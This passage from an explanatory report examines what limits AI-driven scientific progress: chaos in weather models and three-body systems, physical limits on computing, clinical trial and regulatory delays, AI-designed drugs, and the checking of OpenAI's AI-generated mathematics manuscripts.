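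The result is also doubtful evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argue that if some starting state produces a forecast that matches real weather for a month, the atmosphere is most likely predictable for that long. But a chaotic model responds strongly to small changes, so someone who knows what weather occurred can steer the model towards it with changes that correct no real errors in the starting state. The scope for this was limited, because a starting state contains less than 2% as many numbers as the 32-day record it had to match. Yet the adjusted states reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

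Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens the doubt. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a large improvement can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

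Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's gain from the new starting states fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. More than half of the original gain was therefore specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that their month-long forecasts show a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere.

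GraphCast also lacks the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. The version Vonich and Hakim used has grid points about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, too far apart to represent small eddies. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that tiny disturbances don't grow rapidly in many other AI models either, including Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small eddies may matter less to large-scale weather than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but their evidence is the same month-long match with real weather.

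### Three bodies and the Planck length

In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen simulated three equal masses that start at rest and attract one another by gravity. The bodies swing past one another, sometimes for a long time, until one escapes for good.

To check each calculation, they ran it forwards to the escape and then backwards. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, so an accurate calculation should return to its starting point. At close to ordinary computer precision, about half of the 1,212 starting arrangements failed this test. More precise arithmetic helped, but very slowly. The fraction that failed was roughly:

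f = 1.4 × ε^0.029

Here ε is the error the calculation tolerates, with values as low as 10⁻⁷⁰. The exponent is so small that halving the failures takes about 24 billion times more accuracy.

Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about one parsec (3.3 light years) apart. Physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and a parsec is about 10⁵¹ times as long. With ε = 10⁻⁵¹, the formula implies that up to about 5% of such systems would need starting positions more precise than the Planck length, which no instrument could supply, however intelligent its designer.

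The result applies only to systems with no overall rotation, and in a real galaxy, passing stars would disturb the black holes by far more than a Planck length. Other three-body systems are much easier to predict. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes regions of starting positions, scattered among the chaotic ones, where a tiny disturbance doesn't change the outcome. The Solar System is chaotic too, but Boekholt and colleagues cite an estimate that errors in predicting it take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (2.7), which is slow enough for mission planners to ignore.

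### Statistics and control

People often don't need an exact prediction. The least accurate calculations by Boekholt and colleagues, with ε at one in a million, gave the wrong lifetime for many individual systems, but the distribution of lifetimes was statistically indistinguishable from that of the most accurate calculations. An astronomer who wants to know how long such systems usually last can therefore use calculations that take little computing power, even if they are often wrong about individual systems. Climate scientists can likewise estimate the average temperature of a future decade without forecasting its daily weather.

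A controller needs to forecast a system's behaviour only until the next correction. Suppose errors in a machine's position double every second, and a controller measures the position to within a millimetre and corrects it once a second. The machine never strays by much more than two millimetres. Without corrections, a one-millimetre error would grow to about 1,000 kilometres in half a minute if the doubling continued. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and fly only because computers adjust their control surfaces many times a second.

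Chaotic systems can even take less energy to control, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA used very little fuel to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. Small changes to the spacecraft's course grew into large ones under the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun. But control requires frequent measurements and some way to push the system, and nobody can measure or push every gust in the atmosphere.

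Amodei's hopes for biology depend more on control than on exact prediction. He values tools such as CRISPR because they let biologists intervene directly despite the cell's complexity. A doctor who repairs a faulty gene doesn't have to predict every reaction in the patient's cells, though she still has to find out whether the patient gets better.

### What physical law forbids

Chaos already limits weather forecasters, but most physical laws are still too distant to limit research.

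In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. At an absolute temperature of T_abs, the minimum energy is:

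E = k × T_abs × ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines how far chips are from such limits. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

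The room for improvement is much smaller, because each operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time. If each switch erased one bit, the H100 would use about 500,000 times the minimum energy. Reliable switches also need 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, and the wires between them use more.

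Allowing for all this, Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency has been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit around 2043. Landauer's principle, however, applies only to erasing information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that a computer could avoid the principle's minimum energy use by using only steps whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, though engineers have not yet made this practical on a large scale.

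The speed of light already affects chip design. At the H100's clock rate, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, so parts that work in step must be close together. For most experiments, signal delay is trivial. A signal from a data centre to a laboratory on the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. To an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person, that is like a 13-second pause, which is negligible compared with two weeks of growing cells. The delay matters more in space. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and results from a probe to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, would arrive more than eight years after launch.

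The second law also makes many processes irreversible in practice. Amodei's example is that pudding doesn't unstir. Newton's equations would let it separate again if every molecule exactly reversed its motion, but as in the three-body calculations, even a tiny error would grow and prevent the reversal. People can restore order in one place by using energy and adding disorder elsewhere, as a refrigerator does, but the second law sets a minimum on the energy required.

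Some technologies are already close to that minimum. Extracting a cubic metre of fresh water from seawater takes at least about one kilowatt-hour, and good desalination plants use about three. A superintelligent engineer could make the plants cheaper to build, but could cut their energy use by no more than about two-thirds.

Irreversible processes also destroy data. DNA breaks down after an animal dies, and the oldest DNA researchers have read is about two million years old. Dinosaurs other than birds died out 66 million years ago, so even a superintelligent biologist probably couldn't read their genomes from fossils. She could infer parts of those genomes from living birds and crocodiles, but she would have no dinosaur DNA to check her answer against.

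## Clinical trials, regulation and other human constraints

Governments wrote the rules for testing medicines and can change them, unlike the second law of thermodynamics. Amodei thinks much of the delay in clinical trials occurs because most new drugs hardly work. If he is right, better drugs would shorten trials even under today's rules.

An American company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and usually tests it in three phases first. Phase I tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

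*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) studied 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median drug took 8.3 years from its first human trial to approval. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of 10.5 years for a similar period: 2.3 for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the regulator's decision. Trials are the last part of a longer process. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years between the start of a new technology and the first approved drug based on it, with trials taking about eight.

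### Where the years go

Biology, logistics and rules affect each step differently.

| Step | Biology | Logistics | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | little | contracts, staff, drug supply | ethics and regulatory approval |
| Recruitment | how common the disease is | finding willing patients | who may take part |
| Follow-up | how fast benefits and harms appear | keeping patients in the trial | minimum length of follow-up |
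| Analysis | none | checking records | a plan fixed in advance |
| Review | none | the regulator's staffing | what the application must contain |

Hospitals often take months to start enrolling patients in a trial. In nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012, the median hospital needed 255 days to enrol its first patient (*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*). Regulatory approval took 132 days and contracts took 143, with some overlap. The fastest tenth of hospitals needed only 106 days in total. In a single trial of hip fracture surgery, Dutch hospitals took a median of 41 days to start after ethics approval, while Canadian hospitals took 232 (*Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination*). Hip fractures are much the same in both countries, so biology can't explain the difference.

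Recruitment for clinical trials took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, and whole programmes lengthened from 8.9 years to 10, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which uses figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. But IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put the 2024 figures at 15.9 months and 9.3 years, so year-to-year changes may partly reflect revisions.

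The same 2025 edition found that programmes spend 17 months between trials, while companies study results, raise money and decide what to do next. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Their length doesn't depend on how quickly patients' bodies respond, and much of the work is analysis and paperwork, so AI could plausibly remove most of them.

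Follow-up ranges from weeks to years, depending on the disease. Analysis typically takes weeks or a few months. The FDA aims to review priority applications in six months and standard ones in ten, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. Applications that fail their first review are delayed by an average of 829 days, according to Brown and colleagues.

### Would better drugs make trials fast?

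Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need enormous trials to show that it does more good than harm.

In a survival trial, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. The hazard ratio (HR) is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate without it, so a drug with an HR of 0.8 cuts the rate by a fifth. If the two groups are equal in size and d patients die in total, the estimate of ln HR has a standard error of about 2/√d. To be reasonably sure of detecting the effect, researchers need ln HR to be at least z_α/2 + z_β standard errors from zero. Solving for d gives:

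d = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)²/(ln HR)²

z_α/2 is usually set to 1.96, so a useless drug would produce a statistically significant difference, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Setting z_β to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The numerator is then about 42.

The table also illustrates how long such a trial might last if half the untreated patients die within a year and 40 patients join each month until the trial ends.

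| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 3,790 | 4,520 | 113 months |
| 0.8 | 844 | 1,510 | 38 months |
| 0.5 | 88 | 440 | 11 months |
| 0.2 | 17 | 210 | 5 months |

Lowering a drug's hazard ratio from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the number of deaths a trial must record almost tenfold, but shortens the trial only about 3.5-fold. Patients still join and fall ill at the usual rate, and a better drug postpones some of the deaths the researchers are counting.

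If every drug had such a large effect, and phases II and III both became 3.5 times faster, the 10.5 years would shrink to about 5.6. Amodei's claim that "a lot (though by no means all!)" of the slowness comes from weak drugs therefore looks reasonable for diseases that kill quickly. But the calculation favors his claim, because it also speeds up the months spent on contracts and approvals.

*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. The shorter trials fit Amodei's account, since drugs aimed at a marker tend to work better in the patients who receive them. But the FDA took about six months to review either kind.

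Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval spent three years less in development. But the FDA grants this status to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, so part of the time saved comes from measuring an outcome that appears sooner. The fastest drug in their study, the lung cancer treatment osimertinib, took 984 days. The second fastest, elexacaftor for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker's three earlier drugs for the disease each took more than 2,000 days, so the company's experience and the drug's potency probably both helped.

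Other evidence points the opposite way. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the most innovative cancer drugs took 14.3 years from patent to use in Britain's National Health Service, while the least innovative took 11.1. But an innovative drug isn't necessarily more effective, and a company copying an existing drug can follow the approach its original developer used. Drugs for rare diseases need only small trials, yet *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that they typically spent 7.2 years in development, probably in part because suitable patients are hard to find.

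Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, makes the strongest argument against Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Results in rats predict human responses to osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7% of the drugs' phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent even in people at high risk, so a typical phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

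Even a strong drug that works quickly can take years to test and review. Takeda reported that about 70% of patients taking its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The company began phase III trials in late 2023 and expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. Most of that time goes to recruitment, longer safety follow-up, preparing the application and the FDA's review.

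### Rare and late harms

In a reply to Teslo published by Asimov Press, a reader objects that nobody would need 15 years of study if a miracle drug made every patient perfectly healthy within months. That is right about showing the drug's benefit, at least in people who are visibly ill. Showing that a drug prevents disease takes longer, because the patients are healthy at the start and researchers have to wait for the untreated ones to become ill.

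It also leaves out harm. If a side effect affects a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n treated patients is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = 3. The trial with an HR of 0.5 treats 220 people. If none of them has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than 3 in 220 patients, or one in 73. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, they must treat 30,000 patients, however effective the drug is.

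Some harms also take decades to appear. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer in their teens and twenties. No trial that ended at birth could have found these cancers, whatever its size. Greater intelligence could help predict such harms from a drug's chemistry, but regulators couldn't rely on the predictions until researchers had checked many of them against outcomes in real patients.

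### Speed in the pandemic

The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast a trial can go when money is not a constraint. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Both vaccines deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use to make a viral protein, and both drew on years of earlier work on mRNA and coronaviruses.

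Companies overlapped phases that normally follow one another and ran some animal safety studies alongside the first human trials. Governments paid for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, though it wanted at least six months for full approval. It still required a large randomised, placebo-controlled trial and ethics review, and it still analysed the data itself.

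Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. On 9 November, the company announced a strong early result from 94 cases. It applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the required two months of safety data. Because the vaccine was so effective, the safety requirement affected the timetable at least as much as the need to prove benefit.

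Amodei says the Covid vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. The two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart, and the trial counted cases only from a week after the second, so a two-month schedule would have left almost no time to watch for harm. The extra risk might still have been worth accepting when the disease was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. In 2021, after millions of vaccinations, doctors found that mRNA vaccines can inflame the heart muscle, in roughly one in 10,000 young men. Pfizer's trial was too small to detect this reliably.

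RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, is harder to reconcile with the view that weak effects make trials slow. Its organisers at Oxford went from a draft plan to the first patient in nine days. Within about three months, they showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. The effect was modest, with a death rate 0.83 times that of the comparison group. By the events formula, adjusted for RECOVERY's unequal groups, detecting an effect of that size requires about 1,360 deaths, and the trial recorded 1,592.

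It could do this because there were many patients and the outcome was known within a month. The organisers also kept the trial simple. About 175 hospital organisations took part, doctors filled in short forms, much of the follow-up data came from national health records, and several treatments shared one comparison group. There was no placebo, but that matters less when the outcome is death. Patients or their representatives still gave consent, treatment was assigned at random, and an ethics committee and the regulator approved the plan, though much faster than usual.

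### Surrogate endpoints and challenge trials

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. These surrogate endpoints include bone density, which stands in for fractures, and tumour size, which stands in for survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where the FDA accepts quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it does so in only about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

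As with biomarkers of ageing, a drug may improve a surrogate measure without improving the outcome, or may cause separate harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when deaths were later counted in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given either of two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

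More recently, Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People with high levels of it have a greater risk of heart disease. The drug lowers those levels, but KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that it did not reduce major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial.

The lung cancer drug ivonescimab is a less clear case. Summit Therapeutics reported in 2025 that it roughly halved the rate at which tumours progressed or patients died, with a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.52. The HR for death alone was 0.79, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*, the FDA refused approval in November 2026 because the trial had not shown longer survival. But confirming an HR of 0.79 takes about 756 deaths,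 and the trial had only 438 patients. The surrogate may have correctly predicted a survival benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. Later that month, another trial found that the drug delayed progression compared with a leading treatment, but its effect on survival is still uncertain, according to Gardner (2026) in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*.

Better analysis could help find good surrogates, since identifying which markers predict outcomes requires data from many past trials. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures. She attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, little funding for a result that any competitor could use, and an opaque approval process.

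For infectious diseases, researchers can get results sooner by infecting volunteers on purpose. If 1% of people catch a disease during an ordinary trial, 4,000 unvaccinated participants produce 40 cases. In a human challenge trial that infects half the unvaccinated volunteers, 80 of them produce the same number, and results take weeks. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on such evidence, which researchers could collect because doctors can treat cholera reliably.

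Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, are slower and riskier for a new disease because researchers must first produce a suitable strain and find a safe dose. In the first COVID-19 challenge study, British researchers did not infect volunteers until March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. The 36 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 29. A vaccine trial in a similar group would have revealed little about protection in frail 80-year-olds and would have been too small to detect a rare side effect.

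### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and conventional physics-based simulation.

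Rentosertib has a better claim to being an AI-discovered drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes a 71-patient trial that compared three dosing schedules with a placebo. Over 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results*. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients and lung volume only partly predicts survival.

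Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase III for its drug rentosertib in July 2026. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company claim that AI cut the work before animal safety testing from at least five or six years to 18 months. Volunteers first took rentosertib in late 2021, and it took more than four and a half years from then to reach phase III, even though the company planned to skip an intermediate trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

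Newer candidates are at an earlier stage. In October, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that tumours shrank substantially in two of five mesothelioma patients on the highest dose of another AI-designed drug. With only five patients, the true response rate could be from about 5% to 85%. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November but has no drug in human trials, according to BioSpace.

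AI may be raising the share of drugs that pass early trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, well above that of similar companies without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare. *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (PYMNTS) reports a 45% phase II success rate for AI-based companies, against 29% for the whole industry. Roland's phase II result deserves more weight because it compares similar companies, although its sample is small too.

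IntuitionLabs puts the industry's success rates at 47%, 28% and 55% for the three phases of clinical trials, so about 7% of candidates pass all of them. If AI raised only the phase I rate, to 75%, nearly 12% would pass. Companies would get about 60% more successful drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would take as long as before.

Some companies now simulate clinical trials to avoid running those that will fail. KSL reports that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT correctly predicted five of six trial results before they were known. Its one mistake was predicting that pelacarsen would succeed. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

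### The case for the rules and the case for changing them

Today's rules exist largely because of past disasters. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and at least 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Few were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug without better safety data. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe. The Covid-19 pandemic showed why proof of efficacy matters. In March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use on thin evidence. The RECOVERY trial found in June that the drug did not save lives, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation the same month.

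Amodei observes that people generally use medicines once companies have developed them, which isn't true of many other technologies. Drug regulation may be part of the reason, since doctors and patients can't test a drug themselves.

Delaying a good drug also kills people, though nobody can identify them. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, an unnecessary eight-month delay results in more than 6,000 deaths. Regulators rarely face public anger for such delays, as they do for approving a harmful drug, so they have reason to be too cautious. Some checks also duplicate one another. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified, whereas American trials typically need both ethics committee approval and an application to the FDA. Teslo says Australian sites start trials about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal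 interviews with people in the industry.

The fastest trials described here kept their main safeguards. RECOVERY had ethics review and random assignment, and the Dutch hospitals tested the same surgery as the Canadian ones. This is a reason to reduce the delays around a trial before weakening the trial itself.

In 2025, the FDA published a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs and offered vouchers meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. BioSpace reports that the voucher programme may be winding down. The FDA has also issued draft guidance on AI in drug applications and, with its European counterpart, ten principles for using AI in drug development. KSL reports that around the end of September 2026, American regulators announced further measures to speed up trials, which a federal health official said could open a path for predictive AI.

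Most of these changes are too new to judge. Faster review by itself can't do much, because review takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years of development. Abolishing it would make development about 14% faster.

Amodei's figure of about one year for a very effective drug is possible for some diseases. Phase I might take three months, recruitment for a single trial combining the later phases another three, follow-up four, and analysis and review two. Every hospital would have to be ready in advance, and the regulator would have to accept four months of safety data. Trials that have to show that an osteoporosis drug reduces fractures can't meet that schedule under any rules.

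### Grants, permissions and habits

Most scientists never run a clinical trial, but they still have to wait for funders. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that most proposals need years of revision before they succeed. A funder who answered within four weeks would save the cell laboratory in the earlier example about a year, while thinking ten times faster saved it 18 days.

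Ethics committees, animal welfare committees and university lawyers add months of delay. In *An investigation into the factors affecting investigator-initiated trial start-up in Ireland*, 14 of 18 respondents said ethics approval took between one and six months. AI can draft an application in minutes, but if researchers apply more often as a result, queues may grow unless the committees decide faster.

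Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do so, it built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. A university could copy much of this without better AI, although it would have to pay staff to spend part of their time waiting.

Habits can take as long to change as committees take to decide. All eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted named scientists' adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck. But habits can also change quickly. Britain's health service adopted dexamethasone on the day RECOVERY announced its result. It helped that hospitals already had the drug and doctors already knew how to use it.

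## Mathematics and AI research, where no laboratory is needed

Pure mathematicians need no patients, cells or particle collisions, and AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. Most of the limits described so far don't apply in these fields, so they give the earliest evidence of what still slows research when intelligence is abundant. The remaining limit in mathematics is mostly the work of checking and understanding proofs, while in AI research it may be computing power.

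### Records that a computer can check

The degree–diameter problem asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most d links and you can get from any point to any other in at most k steps. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten. A starting point has three neighbours, and each neighbour has two links left, which lead to at most six more points in total, so the maximum is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger combinations, nobody knows the answer. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks anyone has found for 126 combinations of d and k.

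DeBardeleben reports that contributors replaced 192 of these records, in 80 of the 126 cells, between the start of 2026 and 7 October. The rise was abrupt and coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can search for such networks. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase. The count also doesn't measure how much larger the new networks are.

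The problem is close to the best case for applying large amounts of AI reasoning, because a program can check a claimed record by counting links and measuring distances. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relied on similar automatic checks in 2025. A language model kept rewriting programs, and a test scored each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

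Most mathematical results are harder to check, because they are proofs and every step has to be right.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results. The October claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

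Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%, but this figure is unreliable because a family may cover more or less than one problem. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Some of the questions are so specialised that other mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. Some of the problems may have been open only because nobody had tried them.

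### How much of it is right

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, by the repository's count. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

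An outside study, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), gives a similar figure. It examined 38 of the families and initially labelled 19 as having their main result in Lean. It based the labels on the files in the repository and descriptions of them, so the labels don't show that every proof runs or is complete.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's account credits experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but a count this early can't show how many errors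 remain.

Closer checking of another set of OpenAI papers found far more mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, an AI system that looks for mistakes in proofs. Its developers ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints about major problems, and it found a substantial mistake in every one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. It is unclear whether any of the 11 belong to the October release. The result fits Sutherland's expectation that most of the 722 will turn out to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without a Lean proof.

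OSVerify's results suggest that AI can do some of the checking, but they also show that AI reviewers often miss errors. In one case, twelve rounds of review by Claude and OpenAI models found no error in a draft about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. The error may have been very hard to see, or the reviewers may have shared a blind spot. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof by GPT-6 Pro. After the model fixed that error, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

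Lean doesn't miss faulty steps in this way, but it checks only what is in the code. Suppose the code defines "prime" so loosely that it includes every odd number. Lean will then accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a statement mathematicians have been trying to prove for centuries. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

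A similar gap appeared in OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said in September that its model had taken about 88 hours to solve it, and another 17 to formalise and verify the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

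### Why reading becomes the slow step

Suppose one mathematician needs twelve months to find a proof and another needs one month to check it. If AI finds the proof instantly, the whole job becomes 13 times faster, compared with 1.3 times for the cell laboratory. Only faster checking can then speed it up further.

A large release makes checking slower still. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each of the 722 manuscripts, which is only a guess, the total would be about 29,000 hours, or roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Many mathematicians could share the work, but only a few know any one topic well enough to check the manuscripts on it.

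Many of the manuscripts are also badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University also harshly criticised some of the texts, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at had better citations of other authors.

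Better software could make checking much faster, since a Lean proof takes little human time to check once someone has confirmed what it states. But mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, partly because the method may solve other problems. DeBardeleben therefore includes absorbing results into mathematics, along with formalising, reviewing and correcting them, in the work that now limits the field.

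Human understanding limits progress only while people do the next piece of work. An AI could build on results that no person has read, and some of the OpenAI manuscripts already depend on other manuscripts. Reliable checking becomes more important when results build on each other, because one mistake can spread through many later results, as the sign error did.

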